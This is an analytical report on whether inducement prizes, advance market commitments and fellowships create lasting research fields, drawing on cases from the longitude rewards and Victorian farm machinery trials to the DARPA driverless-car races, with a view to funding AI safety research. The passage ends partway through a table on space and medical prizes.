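# Do prizes and fellowships create lasting research fields? The evidence and its bearing on AI safety

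## What makes a research field last

A research field is a community of people who work on shared problems, judge one another's results by shared standards and train newcomers to do the same. Foundations and government agencies sometimes try to start or enlarge such a community, which they call field-building. They can offer a prize, promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, pay fellows, or support a whole subject for decades, as the Rockefeller Foundation did with molecular biology. Any of these may solve a problem or draw people to a subject for a few years without creating a field. A field is durable if it keeps recruiting, training and producing research after its first funder leaves.

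Funders of two young subjects, AI safety and cooperative AI, now face that question. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and governance (the rules and institutions around AI development). Cooperative AI studies how AI systems, and the people using them, can reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements. A typical problem is how two automated negotiators, acting for different companies, can strike a deal that neither has a reason to break.

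### Fields, topics, movements and industries

A topic is only something to study, and hundreds of people in different departments can publish on it without reading one another's work or training any successors. An industry may employ far more researchers than a university field does, but firms choose the problems, keep some results secret and drop the work when it stops being profitable.

Movements are harder to distinguish from fields, because a field often begins as a movement. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) define a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They describe every movement as temporary, since it may fade or may gain academic posts and prestige and become a field. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, is a movement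 that never became a field.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when movements start and succeed. A movement is more likely to start when eminent scholars are unhappy with the ruling ideas of their discipline. Once started, it is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as jobs, research money and prestige. Its chances also improve if members can spend time with possible recruits in places such as laboratories, conferences and university departments, and if they connect their ideas to what people in the discipline already care about. A funder can pay for jobs and meeting places fairly directly, but would find it much harder to create discontent among eminent scholars.

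The theory rests on case studies, including some of failed movements, and critics have questioned this basis. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog essay on the philosophy of social science, objects that the propositions list helpful conditions but leave out how particular institutions, networks and sources of money changed particular disciplines. Frickel accepted part of this criticism. He told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that case studies alone cannot yield general knowledge and that he wanted studies comparing many movements across disciplines and countries.

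### How ten technology fields fared

Snodin, then a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked with Megan Kinniment on a similar comparison of academic fields that aim to develop a technology. Snodin posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Snodin and Kinniment call a field self-sustaining once it can attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders.

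They judge, for example, that clean meat, meaning meat grown from cells, became self-sustaining in 2013. In 2010 it had press attention and some scientific interest, but the Dutch government, a major funder for years, had just cut its support, and they think the work could still have faded. By 2013 some 30 laboratories had taken it up, the first start-ups existed, and a televised tasting of a laboratory-grown hamburger had made the idea widely known.

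Snodin and Kinniment traced ten fields year by year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020, and marked 29 factors as present or absent, including early prototypes, a high-profile paper and a prestigious advocate. Eight fields became self-sustaining, including AI, fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. This took a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work, ranging from 5 years for genetic circuits to 63 for clean meat. The other two fields had not become self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. They were atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme for repairing the damage of ageing.

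Funding did not distinguish the successes from the failures. All eight successes had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from sources that accepted a high risk of failure, in some cases for more than ten years before they became self-sustaining. This is nearly true by definition, since a field that can attract funds will have some. It is more informative that the two failures had also had such money for a decade or more. They lacked an early prototype, and both had met open rejection from mainstream science.

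Most fields, however, had no prestigious advocate even in the year they became self-sustaining. This seems to conflict with Frickel and Gross's emphasis on eminent scholars. The two findings may be compatible, because Frickel and Gross explain how a movement starts, while Snodin and Kinniment date when a field becomes self-sustaining. It is also possible that technology fields win converts with a working device, and that fields without one need eminent supporters more.

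These findings are weak evidence. The same person marked the factors and chose the decisive year for each field, usually after 10 to 20 hours of reading that relied heavily on Wikipedia and web searches. Both failed fields came from futurist circles that the two researchers already knew, so those fields may be unusually ambitious and unusually disliked. The study also did not check whether a field later lost its independence, and Snodin acknowledges that AI may have done so at some point between 1960 and 2000. The median of 18 years is therefore only a rough guide to how long a funder may need to wait.

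### Five criteria of durability

Becoming self-sustaining is close to becoming durable, but a field can look independent for years while it still receives the money that founded it. The five criteria below are this report's own working test. The focus on jobs and recruitment comes from Frickel and Gross, and the focus on independent money comes from Snodin and Kinniment. The "founding funder" is the donor or agency that supplies most of a young field's money.

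1. Newcomers enter whom the founding funder does not pay. Students on university stipends count, and so do established researchers who move over with their own grants.
2. Several independent sources supply the money. Two foundations that take the same adviser's recommendations count as one source, because they would probably leave together.
3. Universities or comparable institutions provide permanent posts and teaching, so that training continues when a particular grant ends.
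4. Researchers share problems and standards of judgement. They can tell a good paper by a stranger from a bad one, and they turn the bad one down.
5. Output continues after the founding funder leaves.

Only the fifth measures durability directly, and nobody can check it until the funder has left. The other four are signs to look for while the funding continues.

### DNA nanotechnology as a test

DNA nanotechnology went without most of these for about twenty years and then acquired them fairly quickly. Its researchers use DNA as a building material, choosing sequences so that the strands bind into planned shapes, lattices and small machines. Nadrian Seeman, a crystallographer at the State University of New York at Albany, had the idea in a campus pub in September 1980, when he remembered an Escher woodcut of fish in a regular array and saw that branched DNA molecules might line up the same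 way. He published the theory in 1982 and, with Neville Kallenbach of the University of Pennsylvania, the first experimental proof in late 1983. The historian McCray (2014) writes in *DNA...From Blueprint to Brick* that Seeman was practically alone in the work for years.

A lack of committed students held Seeman back. In *The Crystallographic Roots of DNA Nanotechnology* (2014), he recalls that he recruited no graduate students in his first seven years at Albany. His undergraduates were heading for medical school and had little stake in the results. He concluded that for anyone who works in a laboratory, "their tomorrow has to depend on their today with you", as he told McCray in the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Nadrian C. Seeman* (2011). In 1988 Kallenbach, by then chair of chemistry at New York University, hired him. Doctoral students joined him at once, and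 the first of them built a cube-like DNA molecule in 1990.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, supplied all of Seeman's funding until 1989 and about two-thirds through the 1990s, with the Navy paying the rest. But NIH did not set out to found this field. Its review panels wanted hypotheses about biology, so Seeman applied for grants on the biophysics of branched DNA and, in his word, had to "bootleg" the nanotechnology from them. "I never proposed this kind of stuff to the NIH," he told McCray. The case is therefore evidence about how a field can last, but only weak evidence about field-building, because nobody was deliberately trying to build this one.

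Seeman credits the DNA computing community with many of the people who later moved into DNA nanotechnology. In 1995 he went to the first meeting on computing with DNA, where he met Leonard Adleman, Erik Winfree and Paul Rothemund. Better tools for making and examining DNA structures then brought in more groups. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* (Snodin and Kinniment) dates the field's independence to 2001, partly because the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large US government programme, was starting up and partly because at least a few separate groups existed by then. The date is a judgement, and a date a year or two earlier or later would be as defensible.

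Ten years later the field seemed secure on the first three criteria. Seeman told McCray in 2011 that fifty or sixty laboratories, perhaps more, did structural work like his own. The Science History Institute's summary of the interview gives a looser count of over a hundred groups. Caltech and Harvard were hiring young researchers in the field. Seeman's own funding had come at various times from NIH, the Navy, the Air Force, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. His laboratory survived when the Navy stopped funding him and when DARPA's large grant ended after about a year and a half.

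The best evidence of shared standards is the field's own refereeing. Scalise and Schweller (2026), in *32nd International Conference on DNA Computing and Molecular Programming*, report 42 proposals for talks from 14 countries or territories. At least three reviewers read each one, and the committee accepted 14 of the 23 full papers. The conference covers computing as well as structures, so its community is somewhat wider than the one Seeman founded. NSF and the University of Arkansas were among its sponsors. A year earlier, the sponsors of the *31st International Conference on DNA Computing and Molecular Programming* included the French research agency CNRS and a French regional government. Sponsoring a conference costs far less than running a laboratory, but the sponsors include bodies that answer to different governments.

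The case falls short on the fifth criterion. The work has continued since Seeman died in November 2021, and ISNSCE, the scientific society he founded, has meetings scheduled for 2027 in Los Angeles and in Pohang, South Korea. But a founder's death is different from a founding funder's departure. NIH was still funding Seeman in 2011, and its share had shrunk because other agencies' funding had grown. DNA nanotechnology could probably do without any one agency, but this has not been tested.

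### Four ways to pay for research

Funders who set out to build a field have to decide when to pay. Push funding, usually a grant, is paid before the work is done, whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding is paid only when someone delivers a result. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence on prizes for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses this distinction to contrast grants with prizes and with promises to buy a future product. Fellowships are push funding, since the fellow is paid even if the research fails.

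An inducement prize is a reward that a funder announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a specified product at a set price once it exists. Both are pull funding. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, honours work that nobody specified in advance. It fits neither push nor pull funding well, because the researcher did the work without any promise of payment. A fellowship supports a person for a fixed period of training or research, often with a mentor.

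| Mechanism | What the money pays for | When it arrives | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | Meeting the stated goal | After someone meets it, usually as a lump sum | The competitors and their backers |
| AMC | Units of a specified product | Unit by unit, once the product exists | The developer, until there is a product to sell |
| Recognition prize | Past achievement | After the work, often years later | Whoever paid for the original work |
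| Fellowship | A person's time and training | Before and during the work | Mainly the funder; the fellow risks time |

Of the four, only the fellowship pays people directly to enter a field. A prize-winner can take the money and go back to other work. An AMC pays producers, so it seems more likely to leave behind an industry than a research community.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Judging whether a mechanism worked requires knowing its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is usually impossible to observe for a single field. In 1981, Seeman learned that George Church, later a well-known geneticist at Harvard, had independently thought of building with DNA. Church did not pursue the idea, but if Seeman had given up, perhaps Church or someone else would have taken it up a few years later, and the work might have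 gone faster at a richer university.

Selection effects make the problem worse. Prize juries honour topics that are already exciting, and fellowship programmes admit applicants who are already able and committed. If those topics and people then do well, some of their success would have come without the prize or fellowship.

Difference-in-differences is a common way of dealing with this. It compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group over the same period. Suppose, to invent a case, that researchers published 100 papers a year on one topic before it won a prize and 180 a year afterwards. On a similar topic without a prize, the number rose from 80 to 120. The estimated effect is

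(180 − 100) − (120 − 80) = 40 papers a year.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the prize's effect at 80 papers. The estimate of 40 assumes that, without the prize, both topics would have gained the same number of papers. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the first topic would have reached 150 papers, and the estimated effect falls to 30.

Researchers usually match each prizewinning topic with one of similar size and history, and check whether the two grew at similar rates before the award. This removes some selection effects, but not all. If the jury chose a topic because of a breakthrough the month before, the two topics may have grown at the same rate in earlier years, but the estimated effect of the prize will still include growth caused by the breakthrough. The estimate will also be too high if the prize draws researchers away from the comparison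 topic.

Rethink Priorities found only a few studies of prizes with a convincing counterfactual analysis. These studies measure outcomes such as patents, papers, citations, co-authors and the number of people entering a topic. The number of entrants comes closest to the first criterion of durability, but it does not show who is paying them.

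## Inducement prizes from the longitude rewards to farm machinery

A funder offering an inducement prize has to specify the result it wants, but it doesn't need to know who can produce it, how, or at what cost. This is the main economic argument for prizes over grants. A grant-maker has to choose the most capable applicant before the work starts, and usually knows less than the applicants do about their chances of success. With a prize, people who think they can meet the goal put themselves forward, and the funder pays only if one of them succeeds.

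The argument for prizes over patents is different. A patent lets an inventor charge a monopoly price for some years, so some people who would have bought the product at a lower price go without it. If a prize pays the inventor instead, anyone can copy the invention straight away. Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes, makes both arguments but acknowledges that most modern prizes let entrants keep their patents. Those prizes lose much of their advantage over patents.

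In a 1983 model that Challenge Works summarises, the economist Brian Wright compared prizes, patents and research contracts. A prize works better than a patent if the funder knows roughly what the invention is worth and what it will cost to develop. If the funder knows neither, a patent works better, because buyers decide what the inventor earns. Both can work better than a research contract when costs are uncertain. Wright also pointed out that teams racing for a single reward may duplicate one another's work and keep their findings secret.

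All of this concerns getting a result. Whether the competitors go on working on the subject afterwards depends on why they entered.

### Why anyone competes

A team has reason to compete if

(chance of winning × prize) + side benefits > cost.

Side benefits are whatever the team gains besides the prize money, such as publicity, skills, a patent or a product to sell. The formula does not account for risk, so a small team that could not survive losing its stake would need better odds.

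Suppose ten equally good teams compete for £1 million and each spends £150,000. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its expected winnings are £100,000, and it needs more than £50,000 of side benefits to make the attempt worthwhile. Together the teams spend £1.5 million, 50% more than the prize.

If the prize money were the only benefit, only six teams would enter. Each could expect about £167,000 from the £1 million prize, but a seventh team would lower that to £143,000, less than the £150,000 each team would spend. The six teams would spend £900,000 in all. So if competitors together spend more than the prize, they either want something besides the money or overrate their chances. For example, ten teams that each believed they had a 16% chance would all enter for the money alone, even though their chances can't add up to more than 100%.

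Prize organisers tend to count the extra spending as a success, as when 26 teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. For field-building, the kind of side benefit matters more than the total. Once somebody wins, the first term of the formula falls to zero, and no team can recover its £150,000 by leaving. A team will stay only if the remaining benefits exceed the remaining costs. A team that entered for publicity has already received it. A manufacturer with a product to sell may well continue, and so may a scientist with publishable results, provided that somebody funds the next piece of research.

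### The search for longitude

The best-known inducement prize began with the Longitude Act of 1714. Sailors could already find their latitude, but not how far east or west they were. The extract from the Act in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* sets out three rewards:

| Accuracy of the method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Within one degree (60 geographical miles) | £10,000 |
| Within two-thirds of a degree (40 miles) | £15,000 |
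| Within half a degree (30 miles) | £20,000 |

The largest longitude reward was worth more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), an American Institute of Physics newsletter article.

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a sailor who knows both the local time and the time at a home port can work out the difference in longitude. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes, so on a six-week voyage a clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. No portable timepiece was that accurate.

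John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, was building pendulum clocks accurate to a second a month by the mid-1720s, as Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* recounts. But a pendulum is useless on a rolling ship. In 1730 Harrison went to London and learned what the reward required. Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, advised him to look for money elsewhere first, according to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*.

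After Harrison's first sea clock made a trial voyage to Lisbon, the Commissioners, whom the Act had appointed as judges, gave him £250. Their 1737 meeting is the first on record, according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*. History Today's *Longitude* describes documents suggesting that the clock reached Lisbon with a very large error, which the Commissioners may not have known. Harrison did not claim the reward and spent another 24 years on research.

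His fourth timekeeper, H4, looked like a large watch and performed well on voyages to the West Indies in the 1760s. The Commissioners, by now known as the Board of Longitude, wanted proof that other makers could copy it. They paid Harrison £10,000 on condition that he explain the design. He built another watch and gave it to George III, who tested it and pressed Parliament to pay more. Harrison received over £23,000 in all, according to *The Longitude Problem*, an online history, but nobody officially won the prize. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a data set of such competitions, lists it as awarded to Harrison. That entry leaves out three decades of payments for unfinished work.

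The rival solution used the Moon, which moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour. A sailor measured the angle between the Moon and a known star, then looked up the time at which an observer at Greenwich would see the same angle. This lunar-distance method needed accurate tables of the Moon's future positions, which the German mathematician Tobias Mayer produced. From 1767 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, published a *Nautical Almanac* based on Mayer's tables. The method was cheaper than a sea clock, or chronometer, but required long calculations.

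### What kept people working on longitude

Historians disagree about how much the £20,000 reward achieved. *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that it achieved little. The Commissioners rejected over a hundred poor proposals before they found one worth a meeting. Mayer, born nine years after the Act, sent his results to Britain only when friends urged him to. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude*, find that the Act stimulated considerable activity in its first two decades, though much of it went into methods that people were already discussing before 1714.

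The invention might also have come at about the same time without British money. The foreword to Gould's *The Marine Chronometer* credits Pierre Le Roy in France with solving the problem almost simultaneously. But France had offered longitude prizes too, so his success is not evidence of what would have happened without any prizes.

The reward and the Board probably helped Harrison in different ways. His trip to London suggests that the reward helped turn a good clockmaker towards sea clocks. The Board's interim payments then supplied much of his living during the decades he spent on the problem. Works in Progress compares the Board to a modern research funder for this reason, and the Board's accounts support the comparison. According to Cambridge Digital Library's summary, the Board spent about £157,000 before it closed, of which only £53,000 went on rewards. Publications took £45,000, salaries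 and overheads £36,000, and expeditions and experiments £23,000.

The Board also kept dealing with watchmakers after Harrison. *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Board tested timekeepers at Greenwich and worked with a few makers, including Thomas Mudge, John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw, while the chronometer became an established technology.

Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, tried to separate these influences with a data set of marine chronometer inventors. The Act did not forbid patents, and the inventors took out many. Burton and Nicholas conclude that the prize brought in key inventors, that progress payments helped finance their research, and that patents led them to disclose their designs. Nicholas's 2015 working paper, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, found that the timing of the Board's payments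 had no systematic effect on entry or patenting. The two findings are compatible if the payments kept a few people like Harrison at work without attracting many others.

Nicholas also found that chronometer patents increased after the Board was dissolved. Some of the increase may have come from patents becoming cheaper to apply for in 1852. Even so, makers kept improving chronometers when there was no longitude reward left to win, most likely because shipowners and navies would buy them.

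Parliament abolished the Board in 1828, but this is limited evidence of whether its work could survive without its original funder. The Admiralty, the government department that ran the navy, kept paying for the almanac and chronometer testing (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *The Death and Rebirth of the Board of Longitude*). An industry with customers and a government service with a budget survived. The astronomers who supplied the theory had belonged to an established field before the Act.

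### A century of prizes for farm machinery

One famous case cannot show whether prizes usually work. The best statistical evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. For *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected data on 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 and matched them with British patents.

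The Society announced its annual prizes about a year ahead. Its engineers then tested the machines, often severely. They measured the pull each plough needed, ran reapers through standing crops and drove traction engines over rough ground. Judges could withhold an award, and in 1877 they refused a gold medal to every sheaf-binding machine in the trial, including one by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. An improved McCormick machine won the medal the next year.

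Brunt and colleagues estimated how the number of patents in each of ten categories of machinery varied with the prizes on offer. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected patents) = a × log(prize money) + b × medals + controls.

The controls account for each category's usual level of patenting and its trend, and for conditions common to all categories in a given year. They do not rule out a selection effect, because the Society may have offered prizes where inventors were already making rapid progress.

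A change in the rules let the researchers avoid this problem. From 1856 to 1872 the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, so reapers got their turn whether or not reaper design was advancing. In these years *b* was 0.077, which means that each additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents (e^0.077 ≈ 1.08). Rethink Priorities relied on this figure when it judged that inducement prizes can increase innovation.

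This estimate is fragile. Its standard error implies a plausible range from almost zero to about 17%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because there are only ten categories. When the model also includes prize money, the estimate falls to 6% and is no longer statistically significant. Over the whole century, medals had no detectable effect on patents.

The rotation also created a problem, because an inventor who knew that ploughs would come up next year could hold back a finished plough and patent it then. Patents would bunch in prize years even if nobody had invented anything extra. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that some inventors may have patented simply to protect a machine before showing it in public.

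The researchers tested whether prizes merely drew inventors away from other machinery. Inventors were no more likely to switch categories when a prize was on offer, and patents also rose among people who never entered the competitions. The researchers think these outsiders learned from the prize list which problems were worth solving. That is plausible, but one would also expect patents to rise among people who could not win if something other than the prizes caused the increase.

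The finding that medals mattered more than money is somewhat better supported, because it holds for entries as well as patents. Over the century, each extra medal was associated with 12% more entries, and doubling the prize money with 7% more. Offering more cash prizes attracted entrants, but raising the average value of those prizes did not. In the rotation years, doubling the money increased patents by less than 1%, compared with 12 to 16% for a gold medal. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years studied, so the gold medal estimate rests on very few cases.

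Manufacturers competed for the Society's prizes, and valued its medals highly, because its approval helped them sell to farmers. A typical cash prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even the winners did not recover their costs. An academic might value a medal because it helps them get a job, but only if a university has a job to offer.

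Patents are a weak measure of a research community. Inventors patented only about a fifth of the machines in these competitions, and the number of patents depended heavily on fees, jumping after Parliament cut the fees in 1883. More importantly, a patent does not show whether the inventor trained anyone, judged other people's work by a shared standard or worked on the subject again. The study's closest measure of who stayed is a count of repeat entrants. Of the 705 people who competed between 1856 and 1872, 454 did so at least twice. Many of them made machines for a living, which gave them a reason to return that was unrelated to founding a field.

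### Khan's historical case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan believes that today's enthusiasm for prizes depends on a misreading of history. Some premises of her argument are stronger than others.

Economists have praised the French government for buying Louis Daguerre's photography patent in 1839 and giving the process to the public, but Khan searched the records and found that Daguerre never held a French patent. He had obtained a state pension with the help of an influential politician, and he then patented the process in England. Nobody officially won the longitude prize, though Challenge Works still presents it as having produced critical advances in navigation. Burton and Nicholas defend the prize better, crediting it only in combination with progress payments and patents. Their argument supports mixed funding, but it gives little support to a funder who plans to announce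 a prize and wait.

Khan's next premise is that judges choose badly. Among Britain's great inventors before the Second World War, an elite education doubled the likelihood of receiving an award, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. Khan found in *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System* that nineteenth-century prizes were largely unpredictable and unrelated to an invention's commercial success. However, many of these awards were honours or exhibition medals, which judges gave without a fixed target. The agricultural trials were harder to bias, and established manufacturers complained that the prizes encouraged too much competition. A measurable goal is a good safeguard against favouritism, but researchers in a young field may still disagree about what to measure.

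She also argues that prizes attract second-rate inventions. The Society of Arts in London, founded in 1754, refused for many years to reward anything under patent. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan compared several thousand of its prizes with patent records and found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. Works in Progress defends the rule on the grounds that the Society did not want to spend money on inventions that the patent system would produce anyway. The Society advertised a prize for a device to replace the children who climbed inside chimneys to clean them, and the winning machine helped make later child-labour laws workable. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because low market value is a poor objection to a prize for something the market neglects.

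Unclaimed prizes are another problem. By 1820 the main French society for encouraging industry had paid out only about 42% of the prize money it had offered. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, records that the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 in 1852 for a cheap substitute for guano, an imported fertiliser, and nobody won. Advocates can reply that an unclaimed prize costs the funder little, and Brunt and colleagues think that withholding awards made the agricultural prizes more prestigious. Khan's objection is strongest where a competitor meets the goal and still goes unpaid. Inventors who hear of it will value the next prize less, which has the same effect in the entrant's formula as cutting the reward.

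The last premise concerns waste. Rethink Priorities quotes an interview in which Khan said that competitors together invest more than the award in almost all prize competitions. Khan also concludes that prizes were more useful for advertising than for stimulating invention. Challenge Works accepts that competitors spend more than the prize but regards this as an advantage, because they do so willingly and gain a mark of quality that helps them find investors and customers. Either side could be right about a particular contest, since ten teams may learn more than one if they try different methods but waste most of their money if they secretly repeat the same experiment.

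Khan infers that patents generally reward inventors better than prize committees do, because buyers decide what a patented invention is worth. This argument barely applies to research that nobody can sell, where the realistic alternative to a prize is a grant. But the history is unfavourable to prizes in that comparison too. Khan reports that research grants largely replaced inducement prizes in Britain and France during the nineteenth century, and that both the Society of Arts and its French counterpart turned towards technical education. The Royal Agricultural Society continued its competitions for longer, but had to reduce them because the trials were expensive. In 1920 its tractor trials alone cost almost £5,000.

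## Modern prize competitions and the teams they leave behind

Inducement prizes became popular again in the 1990s. Before 1991 they made up 3% of the value of prizes worth $100,000 or more, and recognition prizes made up the rest, according to McKinsey figures quoted by Rethink Priorities. Between 1991 and 2007 their share was 78%. The new contests are easier to follow up than the Victorian ones because many competitors published papers or founded companies.

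### Three races for driverless vehicles

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA used a prize to bring in people from outside its usual contractors. It offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off on 13 March 2004 and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast.

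DARPA announced another race the next day, according to its retrospective (DARPA, 2014), and later doubled the prize. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it received 195 applications for the second race, up from 106 for the first. Thirty-five came from returning teams, so about a third of the original applicants tried again, even though nobody had come close to finishing the first race.

DARPA's staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 at a speedway before choosing 23 to race in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, including a huge truck that DARPA stopped at sunset and allowed to finish in the morning. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, about 11 minutes ahead of a Carnegie Mellon vehicle. All but one of the 23 went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

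Most of the improvement was in software, since the vehicles could already cross the terrain. Teams could also learn from one another, because DARPA required technical papers from them and published those papers. This partly answers the objection that teams competing for a single prize keep their findings secret, although a team could still leave its best ideas out of its paper.

In the Urban Challenge, held in November 2007 on an air base in California, vehicles had to obey the state's traffic rules while driving among other moving cars. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

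By then the contest offered grants as well as prizes. DARPA gave eleven teams up to $1 million each, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from PAVE, Princeton's student team. The grants could have totaled $11 million, about three times the $3.5 million purse.

In the autumn of 2006, DARPA planned to give trophies instead of cash because its authority to pay cash prizes had lapsed. Nearly 80 teams without grants were in the contest when their applications closed in October, even though only trophies were on offer. The Register (2006) reported only in December that a senior Pentagon official had approved the cash. Some teams had probably committed themselves before the money disappeared, or expected it to come back. Far more teams had applied in 2005, but city driving was also a much harder task.

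### Where the teams went next

Scott Wadle, DARPA's liaison to the Marine Corps, said in 2014 that the first race had "created a community of innovators, engineers, students, programmers" and others. A research community already existed, though. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vans since the 1980s, partly with DARPA's money. Kay (2011) notes in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* that the contests were only a small share of the agency's research in this area.

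The races did bring in new people. Stanford's team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, and grew to about 50 members. Its main sponsors were Volkswagen's electronics laboratory, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, the start-up Android and the drinks company Red Bull.

Google funded much of the work that followed. It hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and in 2009 he started its driverless car project. Several others who had competed in the races joined him, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. The project became Waymo, which now runs robotaxis in several American cities. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Bryan Salesky, who had led Carnegie Mellon's software work, co-founded Argo AI with money from Ford. Volkswagen invested later, and the two car makers shut the company down in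 2022.

Other teams applied their work to military vehicles. Oshkosh adapted technology from the truck it had entered for an army load carrier within months. Torc Robotics, which had entered jointly with Virginia Tech, developed self-driving systems for Marine Corps vehicles, and Daimler's truck division bought a majority stake in it in 2019. Two brothers who entered the 2005 race developed a spinning laser scanner, and their company, Velodyne, supplied scanners to five of the six finishers in 2007.

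The work continued after DARPA's contests ended, with money from several independent sources and newcomers whom DARPA did not pay. Google might have hired roboticists anyway, but so many of its first recruits came from the races that the contests probably sped up the work. The armed forces, for whom DARPA had organised the races, fell far short of their goal for 2015.

It is less clear whether the races strengthened university research. DARPA told Congress that applicants to engineering graduate schools were mentioning the 2005 race, but it gave no numbers, and its authority to award prizes was due to expire the following year. Companies can also take researchers away from universities, as Uber did in 2015 when it hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. The clearest legacy of the races is an industry, built partly by people from a research field that already existed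 before the races.

### Sigurdson's study of the 2005 race

The best evidence on how a modern inducement prize affects researchers comes from Sigurdson's 2021 University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Three essays on the impact of inducement prizes on innovation*, which Rethink Priorities reviewed. Sigurdson collected data on more than 1,600 scientists, some of whom had taken part in the 2005 race, and used difference-in-differences to compare professors who took part with those who did not, before and after the race.

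Over the next ten years, participants had about four more distinct co-authors a year, or 31% more, than the comparison group's record would predict. They also published about two more papers a year than the comparison group, which published about five. The extra papers explain at least part of the increase in co-authors, because people who write more papers usually have more co-authors.

A rough calculation suggests that the increase in papers may explain most of the increase in co-authors. If four more co-authors a year was a 31% increase, participants started with about 13 a year, or 2.6 per paper for five papers. Adding four co-authors and two papers gives 17 co-authors and seven papers, or 2.4 per paper. These are rounded averages, but they give no sign that participants needed more collaborators for each paper.

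The extra co-authors included both earlier collaborators and new ones. Participants also wrote more with people from other disciplines, which seems natural after a contest that combined computer vision, control theory and mechanical engineering. The effects were strongest at prestigious universities. However, the increase came mainly from work with people who had not taken part, not from participants writing with one another. This fits poorly with Wadle's claim about a community, at least among professors.

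Professors who enter a robot race may be unusually energetic. Difference-in-differences accounts for this if they had always been more energetic, but not if their careers were about to speed up anyway. Sigurdson therefore used propensity score matching to restrict the comparison group to people whose earlier records made them likely entrants. He also repeated the analysis without the members of the most successful teams. The main result held up, though its size and statistical significance varied. Neither check could detect cases such as a professor who entered because several good doctoral students had just arrived.

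The ten years after the race also included Google's project and a boom in machine learning. If these increased demand for the participants' skills more than for other people's, the 31% includes the effect of that demand. Part of that effect may still be due to the race, since the race helped Google find its staff.

In a second essay, Sigurdson asked whether the race drew attention to particular ideas. He identified research that participants had cited in a journal's special issue and that was published before DARPA announced the prize. He then compared its later citations with those of other robotics research from the same period. The cited research gained 18% more citations, or 36% if he counted only journal articles, but the estimates are very imprecise. Participants may also have chosen methods that were about to become popular anyway.

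For a funder who wants to build a field, the study's main weakness is that its comparison covers only professors. It leaves out the students and engineers who built many of the vehicles, including those who left for Google. Co-author counts also don't show whether the participants trained successors, or who paid them. The study is fairly good evidence that ten years of wider collaboration can follow a contest, but established professors could collaborate more even while their field lost teaching posts and new students.

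### Two space prizes and a medical test

Three other large prizes had very different endings.

| Prize | Purse | Teams | Money behind the teams | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize, 1996–2004 | $10 million | 26 | At least $100 million | Virgin Galactic, which licensed the winner's technology |
| Google Lunar X Prize, 2007–2018 | Up to $30 million, mostly unclaimed | More than 30 | More than $300 million, including government contracts | Three former entrants, which launched Moon missions between 2019 and 2025 |
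| Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, 2014–2024 | £10 million, of which £8 million was for the winner | More than 200 | Small grants to some teams; a large company owned the winner | A test for urinary infections |

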